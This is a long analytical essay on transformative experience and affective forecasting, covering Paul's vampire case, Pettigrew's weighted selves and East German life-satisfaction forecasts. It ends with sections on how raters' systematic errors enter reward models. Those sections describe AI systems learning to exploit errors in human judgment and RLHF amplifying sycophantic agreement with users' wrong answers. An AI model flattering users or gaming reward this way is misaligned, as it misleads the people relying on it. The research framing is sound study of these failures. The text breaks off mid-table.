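Even with mixed evidence, a person might treat the decision like any other gamble. Bykvist and Stefánsson argued in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017) that ordinary reasoning about expected value can deal with this kind of uncertainty. Richard Pettigrew discusses a similar approach, called "fine-graining", in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). A woman can divide parenthood into several possibilities, such as loving it and regretting it, and ask how likely each is, instead of putting one value on parenthood as a whole.

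Suppose she rates her present life at 6 out of 10. From what parents have told her, she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that parenthood would be worth 8 to her and a 30 percent chance that it would be worth 3. The expected value of having a child is then

0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5

This is higher than 6, so she should have the child, although she has no idea what either outcome would be like.

But the decision depends heavily on the 70 percent. Parenthood is worth choosing only if the chance of the good outcome is above 60 percent. If she knows only that the chance is between 50 and 80 percent, the expected value is between 5.5 and 7, and she can't decide from the calculation alone. Better evidence would reduce this practical difficulty, but the calculation also assumes that the 8 and the 6 are on the same scale. If she would give parenthood an 8 only because having a child had changed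 her values, she still has to decide whether that 8 should count.

### The shark problem

Paul makes an exception for some terrible experiences. She thinks people can know that being eaten by sharks would be bad, whatever it is like, so they don't need to imagine it before refusing. Critics have argued that this exception undermines her rule, a difficulty they call the shark problem.

One thought experiment about Paul's view involves a long series of possible months, each very different from anything the chooser has lived through. The first contains one second of intense pain, the next two, and so on. Paul's view implies that the chooser can't compare the early months with her present life, because she can't imagine them. But the late months contain so much pain that she can know they would be worse. Somewhere in between, one more second of pain must turn a month she can't judge into one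 she can.

Suppose this happens after 500,000 seconds of pain, or nearly six days. She could then tell that 500,001 seconds would be worse than 500,000, but not that 500,000 would be worse than one. The critics argue that making the boundary vague doesn't help, because her ability to judge would still depend on tiny differences in pain. They conclude that it is more plausible to give up the claim that people must have had an experience to evaluate it.

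The shark problem is a strong objection to an all-or-nothing version of Paul's view. It is compatible with a weaker version, in which people can recognise very good and very bad futures from general knowledge but need imagination to compare futures of similar value. The forecasting research gives this version some support, since people are good at predicting whether an event will feel good or bad and much worse at predicting how strongly they will feel. On this view, choosing between a good life with children and a good life without them would remain difficult.

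Other philosophers deny that transformative experiences are beyond imagination. Randell points out in *Familiar transformative experiences* that if people can imagine them, it is unclear in what sense they are epistemically transformative.

### Four studies of transformative experiences

If imagination fails for transformative experiences, people's forecasts about them might be less accurate than their other forecasts. In *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (2022), Mathony and Messerli tested this using the 84 studies that Levine and colleagues had combined in 2012. They classified an experience as transformative if it was both new in kind and likely to change a person's preferences. A serious disease would qualify, but a football match would not.

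They left out studies of particular emotions, which made up about 30 percent of the total, and studies that mixed transformative experiences with others. That left 4 studies of transformative experiences, with 926 participants, and 44 of other experiences, with 4,104. They ignored the direction of each study's error so that overestimates and underestimates would not cancel out. They also gave larger studies more weight. The average error was *g* = 0.71 for transformative experiences and 0.70 for the others.

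Mathony and Messerli also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference between two averages is too small to matter, because finding no significant difference does not prove that the averages are equal. They set the limit at 0.24 standard deviations, the smallest effect they found that psychologists regard as clinically relevant. The difference was well within that limit, and they concluded that their study "falsifies Paul's main argument".

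Four studies can't support such a firm conclusion. Mathony and Messerli treated the 5,030 participants as independent observations, although all the people in a study shared one estimate of the error. If the four studies happened to involve easily predicted events, adding participants to them would not correct this. A rough recalculation from the published figures, with each study counted once, gives a margin of error of about 0.34 in either direction, so forecasts about transformative experiences could be much more or less accurate than other forecasts. The limit of 0.24 is easy to misread because Mathony and Messerli measured it in standard deviations of the studies' effect sizes. Their graph shows that it corresponds to a difference in *g* of about 0.10.

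Using absolute values prevents one study's overestimate from cancelling another's underestimate, but individual errors can still cancel within a study, as the medical students' did. Paul's argument concerns whether a person can tell what her own life would be like, so it predicts individual errors, which a study's average can hide. A better test would compare the average size of individual errors, or how well forecasts predict who will be happier.

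The happiness questions are also a problem. Levine and colleagues showed that people overestimate most when researchers ask about general happiness some time after an event. That common error could hide a difference between transformative and other experiences. Mathony and Messerli also acknowledge that they can't tell how participants made their forecasts. If participants predicted life with a disease from what they had heard about patients, accurate forecasts would support Dougherty and colleagues but would not show that imagination works.

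Mathony and Messerli argue that happiness is a reasonable measure of subjective value because Paul herself often links the two. But Paul also thinks an experience can be valuable for what it reveals, even if it makes a person less happy. A happiness rating also doesn't record whether the person's values have changed. A woman might predict a happiness of 7 because she loves her work, and later report a 7 because she loves her daughter. Her forecast would look accurate even though she had not foreseen what would matter to her.

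The study provides weak evidence against the idea that average forecasts of happiness are much less accurate for transformative experiences. It doesn't address which values a person should use.

### When the change produces its own approval

One of the vampires in Paul's book used to be a vegetarian who practised Buddhism and yoga. Another vampire bit her against her will, and now she loves being a vampire too. If the bite makes everyone approve of having been bitten, a human can't learn much from the vampires' unanimous approval.

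The Mystery Closet shows why. Visitors presumably leave with the tastes they went in with, so their reports are evidence about whether the experience suits those tastes. Suppose a visitor would praise the closet 90 percent of the time if it were good and 10 percent of the time if it were bad. Someone who starts at even odds should move to 9 to 1 that it is good after one favourable report, and to 81 to 1 after two independent ones. But vampires would be equally likely to praise the bite whether or not it was good by human standards, so even a thousand of their reports should not change the odds.

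The reports are still evidence of how vampires feel, so someone deciding whether to become one can rely on them if she only wants to know how pleasant her life would be. Jon Elster's test for adaptive preferences, which is whether people would keep a preference if they had more options, doesn't help her decide, because Paul's vampires say they would never go back, even if they could.

Parenthood can have a similar effect. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus and is deciding whether to become pregnant now or in three months. A child conceived now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40, a risk she can avoid by waiting. Once she has a child, she will probably love that child so much that she would not exchange it for any other. She can correctly predict that she will be glad if she goes ahead now, but this is no reason to do so, because she would presumably be just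 as glad of the child she had after waiting.

### Whose values should decide

The vampire case is harder than Deborah's, because Deborah can wait and approve of the decision both now and later. Suppose the human and the vampire she would become rate the two lives as follows, on a shared scale from 0 to 10.

| Life | By her human values | By her vampire values |
|---|---|---|
| Staying human | 6 | 3 |
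| Becoming a vampire | 2 | 9 |

A woman offered the chance to become a vampire prefers to stay human, but after the bite she would be glad she had changed. Paul proposes that she set both judgments aside and ask whether she wants to discover who she would become. Paul calls the value of this discovery revelatory value. In *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book, Bykvist (2015) says this value does not depend on whether the new experiences are good or bad.

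With this approach, the vampires' enthusiasm can't mislead her, because she decides by something she cares about now. But the approach gives her no way to tell a good transformation from a harmful one. Joining a cult that would make her love its leader would also be a discovery. If she refuses because she would hate to become such a person, she is relying on her present values and on some idea of what the change would do to her. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, argues that Paul's solution has some truth in a narrow set of cases, where people try a new taste in safe surroundings and nothing else important is at stake. Those cases would include eating durian for breakfast but not becoming a vampire.

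Pettigrew proposes that a person whose choice may change her values should count the values of all her selves, much as a group combines the views of its members. The value of each option is a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves would rate it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he says that her present self has something like a moral duty to the others, although she may be allowed to give her present values a bit more weight.

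Leaving out her past selves, let *w* be the total weight of her future selves. If she stays human, she never acquires vampire values, so all her selves rate that life at 6. The value of becoming a vampire is

2(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 2 + 7*w*

This is more than 6 when *w* is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57, so with equal weight on present and future, she should stay human. But if each future year counts as a separate self with the same weight as her present self, two years as a vampire are enough to justify becoming one. Since vampires live for ever, she should become one even if her present self counts ten times as much as each future year, because 14 years would then be enough.

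Much therefore depends on how she sets the weights, which is the subject of the second half of Pettigrew's book. He also has to explain how a vampire's 9 can be compared with a human's 2, which is a harder version of the problem that patients may use a rating scale differently after falling ill. The formula has a more specific weakness with changes that produce their own approval. If the bite made vampires rate their lives at 10, the case for being bitten would become stronger, although a vampire's life would be no better by human standards. The formula works well for Deborah, because waiting is better if she gives her present values any weight, provided she would love either child equally.

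In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), the philosopher Agnes Callard examines how people come to have new values by pursuing something before they can fully appreciate it. One example is a beginner who sets out to learn to enjoy classical music, knowing that she doesn't yet hear what is good about it. Callard calls her reason for listening "proleptic", or anticipatory, because it is based on a value she only partly understands so far. In her book *Aspiration*, Callard calls this process of working towards a new value "aspiration".

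Agnes Callard also challenges the idea that a single decision turns someone into a different person. Thomason explains in a review of Callard's *Aspiration* that people who want to be parents often imagine parenthood, read about it and spend time with children before they decide to try for a baby. That decision is one step in a longer change.

On this view, the beginner's later love of music can count in favour of her decision because she was working towards it. The yoga-practising neighbour wasn't working towards a love of being a vampire when a vampire bit her, so that love can't count in the same way. Someone who asked for the bite might have been aspiring to something, but she couldn't have tried being a vampire a little at first and stopped if she disliked what she was becoming.

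A slow change can still go wrong. A recruit who joins a cult over several years may sincerely believe that she doesn't yet understand its teachings, and each meeting may make the next seem more convincing. She fits much of Callard's description of an aspirant, and by the end she too approves of what has happened to her. Callard's account explains how it can be rational to pursue a value before fully grasping it, but we need other evidence to tell whether the beginner or the recruit has found something worth valuing. The recruit might get some by spending a few months away from the group and talking to people who have left. The vampire's friend can't do the same, because nobody has ever changed back.

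## From events in one's own life to judgments of whole futures

Someone deciding whether to become a vampire is choosing a new life for herself. People can also judge a new life for everyone, for example by saying how good a world would be in which nobody had to work for a living. But nearly all the evidence on forecasting errors comes from smaller questions, such as how a person will feel after a break-up, a bad grade or a move into a student house. Applying it to whole worlds takes an argument like this:

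1. People mispredict how events in their own lives will make them feel, and their errors lean in known directions.
2. The causes of these errors work in the same way when people imagine a different world.
3. People judge how good a world would be by predicting how they or others would feel in it.
4. When the prediction and the later feeling disagree, the feeling is the better guide to how good the world is.
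5. People's judgments of whole worlds are therefore wrong, and in the same directions.

The claim about people's own lives has good support, at least for general mood some time after an event. The three claims that link it to the conclusion are much less certain.

### When the rest of life changes too

Football fans exaggerated the effect of a match partly because they forgot about classes, meals and essays, which went on as before whoever won. Someone who loses her job likewise keeps her friends, her flat and her Sunday walks. In a world without paid work, her friends would have no jobs either, and the schools, the shops and the small talk at parties might be different. Reminding her of the rest of her life might not make her forecast more accurate, because she would have to predict how the rest of her life would change too.

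The weighted average from the focusing illusion shows how this affects the error. Suppose free time really has a weight of 0.2 in the quality of her life, and everything else has 0.8. Because she is thinking about free time, she gives it a weight of 0.5, and she assumes everything else will stay the same. If her free time improves by 3 points, she predicts a gain of 1.5 points, whatever happens to everything else.

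| Rest of her life | True change | Predicted change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | +0.6 | +1.5 | 0.9 too high |
| 2 points better | +2.2 | +1.5 | 0.7 too low |
| 1 point worse | −0.2 | +1.5 | 1.7 too high |

A person who focuses on one change in her life exaggerates its effect on her happiness when the rest of her life stays the same, as it does after most personal events. In a new world, where the rest would change too, the same focus could make her underestimate a large gain or mistake a loss for a gain. People who imagine other worlds may well give too much weight to whatever they picture, but it doesn't follow that they expect too much happiness or too much misery.

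Schkade and Kahneman had global warming in mind when they compared California with the Midwest, because people's beliefs about how a changed climate would affect future generations may influence how urgent the problem seems. They suspected that people exaggerate the harm to future generations' happiness because they underestimate how well those generations will adapt. The Electric Power Research Institute, which is funded by the electricity industry, paid for the study.

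Their results support a narrower claim. The students compared two regions of one rich country, with the same currency, similar universities and much the same food in the shops. Global warming could also affect harvests, coastlines and where people can live, and comparing Los Angeles with Ohio can't measure those effects. Schkade and Kahneman also acknowledged that adaptation has limits, writing that "it is not nice to be cold and wet". Midwesterners were less satisfied with their weather even though everyone around them had the same weather.

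The same paper reports a smaller survey, in which 119 students estimated how often paraplegics are in good and bad moods. Students who had never known a paraplegic thought bad moods were more common than good ones (43 percent against 32). Those with a paraplegic friend or relative thought the opposite (20 percent against 53). The survey did not ask paraplegics, so it can't show which group was closer to the truth. But knowing someone in the situation evidently made a large difference to the estimates, and people judging life in the year 2100 have no such acquaintance to draw on.

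### Coping with what everyone has to accept

The experiments on immune neglect used small private setbacks, such as a rejection letter. The psychologist Kristin Laurin studied whether people also come to terms with public changes. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018) describes three of her studies. In San Francisco, people surveyed on the Tuesday after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect viewed the ban more favourably than people surveyed on the Tuesday before. Americans also viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably in the three days after his inauguration than before it. This tended to be true even of those who had preferred another candidate or thought he performed badly at the ceremony.

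In the third study, smokers in Ontario estimated how much of their smoking they did in parks and on restaurant patios, where a new law was about to ban it. Those who answered again after the law took effect gave lower estimates of how much they had smoked there before the ban, which made the law seem less of a nuisance. Those who answered again just before it took effect did not change their estimates.

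Laurin concludes that opinion polls about a proposed change will overestimate the eventual opposition to it. Her results suggest that coping extends to laws and governments, and that it can start within days, before people have had much chance to see how a policy works. But her participants gave opinions, not forecasts, so the studies can't show that people failed to foresee that their opinions would change. A better opinion of a law also isn't evidence that life under it is better, because people can come to terms with a bad government too, as Sen's and Elster's work on adaptive preferences suggests.

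Some reforms get a different response. *How do I carry all this now?* examined Chile's nationwide ban on plastic bags in 2019 and found strong public resistance. It attributes the resistance partly to the ban disrupting shared practices rather than changing one habit at a time. The two findings are compatible, since average opinion can improve a little while some people protest loudly. But someone who had read only about coping would not have expected the protests.

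A law can even make people mind something more than they did before. Depoorter and Tontrup's *Aspirational Laws in Action* used a randomised field experiment to study a public smoking ban that nobody enforced. It found that such a ban can make people more sensitive to others' smoking, whatever they think of the law and whether or not the smoke materially harms them. Someone predicting how she would feel about a stranger's cigarette in a country with a ban would therefore have to foresee that her own standards would change. If she overlooked this, she would underestimate her annoyance, which is the opposite of the error that immune neglect causes.

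Covid lockdowns changed daily life for whole countries at once. *Subjective well-being during the 2020–21 global coronavirus pandemic* found that negative feelings rose at the start of lockdown, returned to their earlier level within three weeks at most, and then fell below it. The study doesn't attribute this only to people getting used to lockdown, because lockdowns also reduced the danger of infection. *Should We Cheer Together?* lists studies that found higher wellbeing during lockdowns in France, Britain and the United States, but also one that found lower satisfaction with work and family life in Germany. These studies recorded how people felt, not how they had expected to feel, so they can't show a forecasting error in either direction.

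### East Germans forecast their lives in a new country

German reunification in 1990 comes closest to a proper test, because a survey recorded both forecasts and later reports. Within about a year of the fall of the Berlin Wall, East Germans had a new government, a new currency and a market economy. From 1991, a large household survey asked them each year how happy they were with their life as a whole, from 0 to 10, and how happy they thought they would be in five years. *How Well Do Individuals Predict Their Future Life Satisfaction?* (Frijters, Haisken-DeNew and Shields, 2003) compared these forecasts with what the same people reported five years later.

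| Forecast made in | Predicted | Reported five years later | Average error | Typical individual error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7.31 | 6.38 | 0.93 | 2.3 | 0.30 |
| 1992 | 6.97 | 6.33 | 0.64 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| 1993 | 6.74 | 6.41 | 0.33 | 2.2 | 0.32 |
| 1994 | 6.58 | 6.55 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0.37 |

The last two columns follow from the variances that Frijters and his co-authors published. The typical individual error is the square root of the average squared error.

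In 1991 East Germans expected to be almost a point more satisfied in 1996 than they turned out to be. Neither question mentioned reunification, so the mismatch that Levine and colleagues found in other studies probably doesn't explain the gap. General optimism about the future explains only some of it, since West Germans overpredicted by 0.29 on the same questions that year. The East Germans were right that life would get better, but they expected to be about as satisfied in five years as West Germans already were, and they were still well behind at the end of the decade.

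The forecasts resemble people's overpredictions of how much good news will benefit their own lives. Odermatt and Stutzer (2017) compared forecasts people made just after a personal event with their later reports over the same interval. They found systematic errors, and thought those after widowhood, unemployment, disability and marriage arose at least partly because people didn't foresee how much they would adapt. East Germans may likewise not have foreseen how quickly they would take full shops and foreign holidays for granted.

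They may also have been wrong about the economy. In a popular slogan of the time, they asked Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, to lead them by the hand to the "economic wonderland". If the economy disappointed them, they may have misjudged jobs and wages rather than their own feelings. Frijters and colleagues accept that they can't tell from their data whether the whole population made a forecasting error or the economy suffered shocks that nobody anticipated. This ambiguity is worse for whole societies than for football matches, because many more facts can turn out differently.

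Most of the error the researchers could explain was common to everyone. This shared error accounted for about a fifth of the average squared error in 1991, while age, schooling, income and all the other personal characteristics together accounted for about 2 percent. People who had moved to the West were an exception, overpredicting in 1991 by about 1.35 points more than similar people who had stayed, although the group was small.

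The average error had almost disappeared by 1994. Frijters and colleagues think East Germans had learned what to expect from the new system, and the slightly higher correlation supports this. Luck may also have helped, since the researchers checked the 1994 forecasts in 1999, a boom year in East Germany. Individual forecasts were still off by about 2 points. If learning was the main reason for the improvement, people needed several years in the new society before their forecasts of their own satisfaction were roughly right even on average, and someone judging a society that doesn't exist yet can't get that experience.

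Comparable research on technology is hard to find. No researchers appear to have asked people how they would feel in a world with smartphones, for example, and then asked them again once smartphones were common.

### Sadness and the number of dead

When forecasts and feelings about large events disagree, the feelings may be the worse guide. *The Death of Hundreds Is Just a Statistic* (Nautilus, 2015) describes experiments that the psychologists Elizabeth Dunn and Claire Ashton-James published in 2008. Some participants read a summary of a newspaper article about either 5 or 10,000 deaths, then predicted on a 9-point scale how sad they would feel if they read the whole article. They predicted more sadness for 10,000 deaths than for 5. Other participants read the full article, and they were about as sad about 5 deaths as about 10,000.

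Each forecaster saw only one death toll, so comparing the two tolls cannot explain why their predictions differed. But the forecasters saw only a short summary, in which the death toll was most of the information, while the readers saw a full article with many other details that might upset them. The forecasters may therefore have given the death toll too much weight, as in a focusing illusion.

In another experiment, participants read about 15 or 500 deaths, and some also saw photographs that they believed showed the victims. Those who saw photographs felt sadder about 500 deaths than about 15. Readers evidently can respond to a larger number of victims, but the written number alone isn't enough. Nautilus doubts that photographs would help with much larger numbers, because 90,000 faces would look like patterned wallpaper.

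The forecasts were wrong as predictions of sadness, but taken as judgments of how bad the disasters were, they were at least in the right order, because 10,000 deaths are worse than 5. Anyone who treated the readers' feelings as the correct measure would have to conclude that the two disasters were equally bad.

Even a hedonist has no reason to accept that conclusion. If only feelings matter, the value of a world with *n* people is the total of everyone's experienced utility:

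value = Σᵢ ∫ *u*ᵢ(*t*) d*t*, for *i* = 1 to *n*

where *u*ᵢ(*t*) is how person *i* feels at time *t*. (Some philosophers would use an average, or count the worse-off more.) A reader's sadness is part of one of these *n* terms. The happiness that the victims would have had, and the grief of their families, make up many others. Experienced utility can be a reasonable standard for judging a disaster, but only if it includes the people the disaster affects most.

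How shocking a disaster feels also depends on what people are used to. In a survey described by the British Academy, people's reactions levelled off more as the number of deaths rose in Japan and the United States, which have relatively few large disasters, than in India and Indonesia. A medium-sized disaster should seem less shocking where mass deaths are more common. If someone predicts that she would be horrified to live in a world with frequent massacres, and its inhabitants are less horrified than she expects, she has mispredicted their feelings but hasn't overestimated how bad the massacres are.

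Something similar may have happened after 11 September 2001. *Adolescents React to the Events of September 11, 2001* (Whalen, 2004), the diary study mentioned earlier, found no change in the everyday moods of 171 adolescents who lived far from the attacks and were already taking part in a study of stress and health. *Linguistic markers of psychological change surrounding September 11, 2001* (2004) analysed people's writing and found that their mood was back to normal after two weeks, though they continued to write in a more detached way for weeks longer.

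The diaries show that a terrible public event can have little effect on the everyday mood of people far away. They aren't evidence of a forecasting error, because nobody in these studies had forecast their reaction. Some people far away may also have suffered more than the diaries suggest. The University of Michigan's *Sept. 11 affected children's mental health beyond New York City* (2004) reports signs of post-traumatic stress in children across the country two years later, including those with no direct exposure. Either way, the moods of distant teenagers don't measure how bad the attacks were.

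Doré and colleagues collected forecasts that 202 adults made in 2001 about how they would later feel about the attacks. The forecasts were accurate, correlating at about 0.57 with the adults' later feelings, twice the average that Mathieu and Gosling found. The adults even foresaw that their fear would fade faster than their anger. They did well partly because they could start from how they already felt about the attacks. Doré and colleagues point out that current and past feelings would be less useful for an event that has never occurred, particularly if the person has never experienced anything like it. An imagined world is usually such an event.

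### Judging a world without predicting a feeling

People sometimes judge a future without relying on a forecast of feeling. A person may expect to be comfortable in a society with a hereditary ruling class, and expect most of its citizens to be content, but still think it a bad society because it is unjust. Learning that the citizens would be even happier than she expected might not change her mind. Similarly, a reader of Econlib (2010), an economics website, had little doubt that future people would adapt to a changed climate, but objected that other forms of life might not. A perfect forecast of human happiness would not answer that objection.

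Research on imagined societies suggests that people consider many things besides feelings. *Collective futures*, by Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, reports eight studies in which a total of 595 people imagined society in 2050 after a change such as legal marijuana, relaxed abortion laws or success in limiting climate change. To learn which expectations could drive political behaviour in the present, the researchers had participants rate how that society would differ from today's in crime, inequality, education and technology, in how warm, competent and moral its people would be, and in what those people would value. Hardly any of the ratings are forecasts of how the participant would feel.

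People can still make large errors about such things. Someone may be quite wrong about whether legal marijuana would increase crime, for example. But that would be an error about facts, and research on break-ups and exam results doesn't show whether people would overestimate or underestimate the effect.

Expected happiness does play some part. *Collective future thinking and contemporary climate action* reports that imagining a sustainable society makes people more willing to act on climate change, but that the effect depends on how attractive they find that society. Emphasising benefits such as stronger communities and greater wellbeing strengthens the effect. Judgments of a world therefore probably combine moral views, factual beliefs and forecasts of feeling. The known forecasting errors apply directly only to the forecasts of feeling, and nobody seems to have measured how much these contribute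 to the overall judgment. *No time like the future?*, the introduction to a journal's special issue on the subject, acknowledges that psychologists have only recently begun to study it.

### Which errors are likely to carry over

The focusing illusion is the error most likely to carry over to judgments of whole futures, because it doesn't depend on personal events or on coping. Schkade and Kahneman compare it to an older finding that people estimating why a car won't start give too much weight to the causes on a list and too little to those grouped as "other". Any description of a world also leaves out nearly everything in it, so someone who reads three paragraphs about a world without work may give too much weight to whatever the paragraphs mention, even if she is judging how just the world is rather than how happy its people are.

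Projection bias probably affects judgments of whole futures too, and may be stronger there. A hungry office worker has at least been full before, whereas a person today has never had the tastes of someone who grew up without paid work. If she asks how much she herself would enjoy that life, she is likely to rely too much on her present taste for careers and promotions. Whether this is a mistake depends on whose tastes should count, which Paul and Pettigrew disagree about.

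It is harder to say whether people would exaggerate their happiness or misery in another world. Laurin's results suggest they might overestimate how much they would mind a new law they could soon get used to. They might underestimate how much they would mind a constant discomfort, or a wrong they had learned to notice in the new society. The East German figures are the only direct evidence, and they show that people were too optimistic about one change that most of them welcomed.

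Anticipated regret should matter less, because a person who only judges a world has made no choice she could later blame herself for. Loss aversion could still apply. If she takes today's world as the starting point, she may give more weight to what a new world lacks than to what it adds, and so rate unfamiliar worlds too low. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test could help detect this bias.

A better test of the whole argument would use a reform that some regions introduce before others, such as a shorter working week. Before it began, researchers would ask people in every region to predict its effects on pay and hours, as well as their own daily mood and that of other residents. They would also ask how good a society with the reform would be. A year later, they would measure moods in all the regions and compare them with the forecasts. People who had correctly predicted the effects on pay and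 hours but not their own mood would have made an affective forecasting error, which the East German data can't isolate.

The researchers could then go to people in regions still waiting for the reform and tell a random half of them how residents felt where it had already happened. If the people who were told this changed both their predictions of mood and their opinion of the reformed society, their opinion must have depended partly on their predictions. If they changed only their predictions, their opinion must have rested on something else.

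## How forecasting errors enter a model trained on human ratings

A developer could train a value model on answers like these by asking people which of two futures they would prefer and fitting scores to their choices. The worry about such a model rests on a short argument:

1. People who rate futures they have not lived through rely partly on forecasts of how those futures would feel.
2. These forecasts contain systematic errors.
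3. A value model fitted to the ratings treats the errors as part of the value.
4. Training an AI system to get high scores then favours outcomes that people overrate.

The last step is a specific case of a more general possibility, that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgment. Kaufmann and colleagues mention this possibility in their survey of the training method as one of the pitfalls under debate.

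### What raters judge now

Whether ratings contain forecasts depends on what developers ask people to rate. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) say that people's preferences between replies are usually still central to training AI assistants, often together with synthetic data based on written principles. Their description does not include rating whole futures, so the argument about whole futures concerns a possible use of value models rather than current training as described here.

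A weaker version of the argument already applies to ratings of advice. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to take a job in Lisbon, gets an enthusiastic answer and gives it a thumbs-up the same evening. The quality of the advice depends on how the following year goes, so the rating includes a guess about that year, both about facts such as the rent and about how the user will feel. Sharma and colleagues note that most preference datasets record such short-term judgments.

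The second premise is well supported for events in people's own lives, but much less so for whole futures, where even the direction of the error is uncertain. But for a model that learns from comparisons, the difference between people's errors about the two options matters most.

### What a shared error does to the scores

Reward models usually turn scores into choices with the Bradley–Terry rule, which dates from 1952. If *s*(A) and *s*(B) are the scores of two options, the chance that a rater prefers A is

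*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a lead of 1 point gives about 73 percent.

Now let *v* be the true value of an option and *b* the error that raters share about it, so that they choose as if it were worth *v* + *b*. The difference that drives their choices is then

(*v*(A) − *v*(B)) + (*b*(A) − *b*(B))

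The scores *v* + *b* fit these choices perfectly, so the model will learn those scores with enough data. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves a slightly more general version of this result, with a preference for familiar formats as an example of such an error. The model ranks the pair wrongly whenever raters' errors favour the worse option by more than the true difference between the two.

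Suppose future A is truly worth 2.0 and future B 1.5, but raters undervalue A by 1.0 because it is unfamiliar.

| Future | True value | Raters' error | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The error lowers A's share of wins from 62 percent to 38 percent, so the model scores B higher. Collecting more ratings makes the developer more confident in this wrong order. If ten raters compare the two futures, A still has about a 13 percent chance of winning a majority by luck, but with a hundred raters the chance falls below 1 percent.

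Errors that differ from rater to rater are less harmful. If half the raters overrate A by 1 point and the other half underrate it by 1 point, raters choose A in about 60 percent of comparisons. The model then slightly underestimates the gap between the futures but ranks them correctly.

An error that applies equally to both options also does no harm, because it cancels out when the model takes the difference. If raters always score unfamiliar futures 1 point too low, the model will still correctly rank two unfamiliar futures or two familiar ones. It will rank a pair wrongly only when it compares an unfamiliar future with a familiar one that is less than 1 point worse.

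This gives some support to the reply that a value model needs only the right order, which people can preserve even when they exaggerate their feelings. If raters double every value, A wins 73 percent of comparisons instead of 62 and still ranks first. But the reply depends on raters exaggerating all the options by about the same factor, which they often don't. Even uniform exaggeration can affect training. Developers commonly limit how far training for reward may move a system from its original behaviour, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving the strength of that limit.

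Reward models learn whatever predicts raters' choices. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) attributes this to the training data, which give the model only the label, not which considerations decided it or how much each one counted. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to use surface cues because they predicted the preferred reply in its training data. If raters reject unfamiliar futures, unfamiliarity will be such a cue, and the model may give low scores to unfamiliar futures that no rater has seen.

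### When the difference is hard to see

Raters can mislead a model even if they have no bias against any option. According to Xing, raters might split evenly between two options either because the options are about equally good or because one is much better in a way that takes effort to notice. The Bradley–Terry rule treats both cases as a small difference in value.

Unfamiliar futures probably often fall into the second group. Suppose raters compare a year in Lisbon, a promotion at home and losing their job, with a hundred comparisons for each pair, and Lisbon is truly the best of the three. They easily see that a promotion is better than losing a job, and choose it 80 times. Lisbon is harder to judge, so they prefer it to the promotion 55 times and to losing the job only 60 times.

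Most raters got each comparison right, yet the model ranks the promotion first. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry rule orders options by their total wins, and the promotion has 125 (45 + 80) while Lisbon has 115 (55 + 60). The promotion gains wins because it is easy to compare with a worse option. Xing constructs a similar example and shows that no single set of scores can fit such choices exactly.

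Xing also found larger inconsistencies of this kind than chance would explain in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from language models. Uneven attention could cause them, but so could differences in taste among voters.

Comparisons alone can't show which explanation is correct, because both would produce the same data. If A wins 38 percent of the time, it may be half a point worse than B, or it may be half a point better but marked down 1 point by raters because it is unfamiliar.

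### Choosing the highest score

Training moves an AI system towards the options with the highest scores, and an option can score highly because it is good or because people overrate it. For example, in a simple method called best-of-*N*, the system produces *N* candidates and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose the candidates' true values and the errors in their scores are unrelated, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the winning candidate's score then comes from its true value and half from error.

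| Candidates | True value of the winner | Error in its score | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Choosing from more candidates makes the score more misleading, as the argument predicts, but it also makes the outcome better. Mistaken scores alone therefore don't make optimisation harmful. The true value falls only if whatever makes people overrate an option also tends to make it worse.

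*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) examines one error that can work this way, a preference for replies that agree with the user. It proves that training makes an unwanted behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is associated with higher reward among the replies the system already produces, where the highest rewards count for more. Training has little to amplify if the system almost never produces the behaviour.

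They then tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. On those questions, increasing the number of candidates in best-of-*N* made the selected reply more likely to agree with the user. On the other questions, it made a correction more likely.

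The experiment gives limited support to the last step of the argument. Stronger optimisation increased the mistake where the scores favoured it and reduced it where they did not. A forecasting error would therefore do similar damage only if it biased the scores in favour of worse futures. A preference for agreement is not a forecasting error, though, and the reward models may sometimes have scored a correction poorly because they couldn't identify the right answer.

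### Feedback before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the argument with mistaken expectations about the future. They trained chatbots to advise customers on online shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the customer chose among three options. The chatbot had a table with the price and eight features of each option, but the customer had to ask about the features. For example, a customer might need 8K resolution and want the cheapest television that has it.

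Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers. It exchanged messages with two shops' chatbots, chose what to buy and generated a preference between the shops' service. In the immediate-feedback version, it generated the preference straight after the purchase decision. In the hindsight version, it first received the simulated outcome, such as whether the television had 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each version.

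They also calculated a "true utility" for each customer. It was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacked the required feature. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid, so the cheapest suitable option scored 1.

The table shows the shop results for one chatbot model, Llama-2-7b. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1. PPO trains the chatbot with a separate reward model, while DPO trains it directly on the comparisons.

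| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
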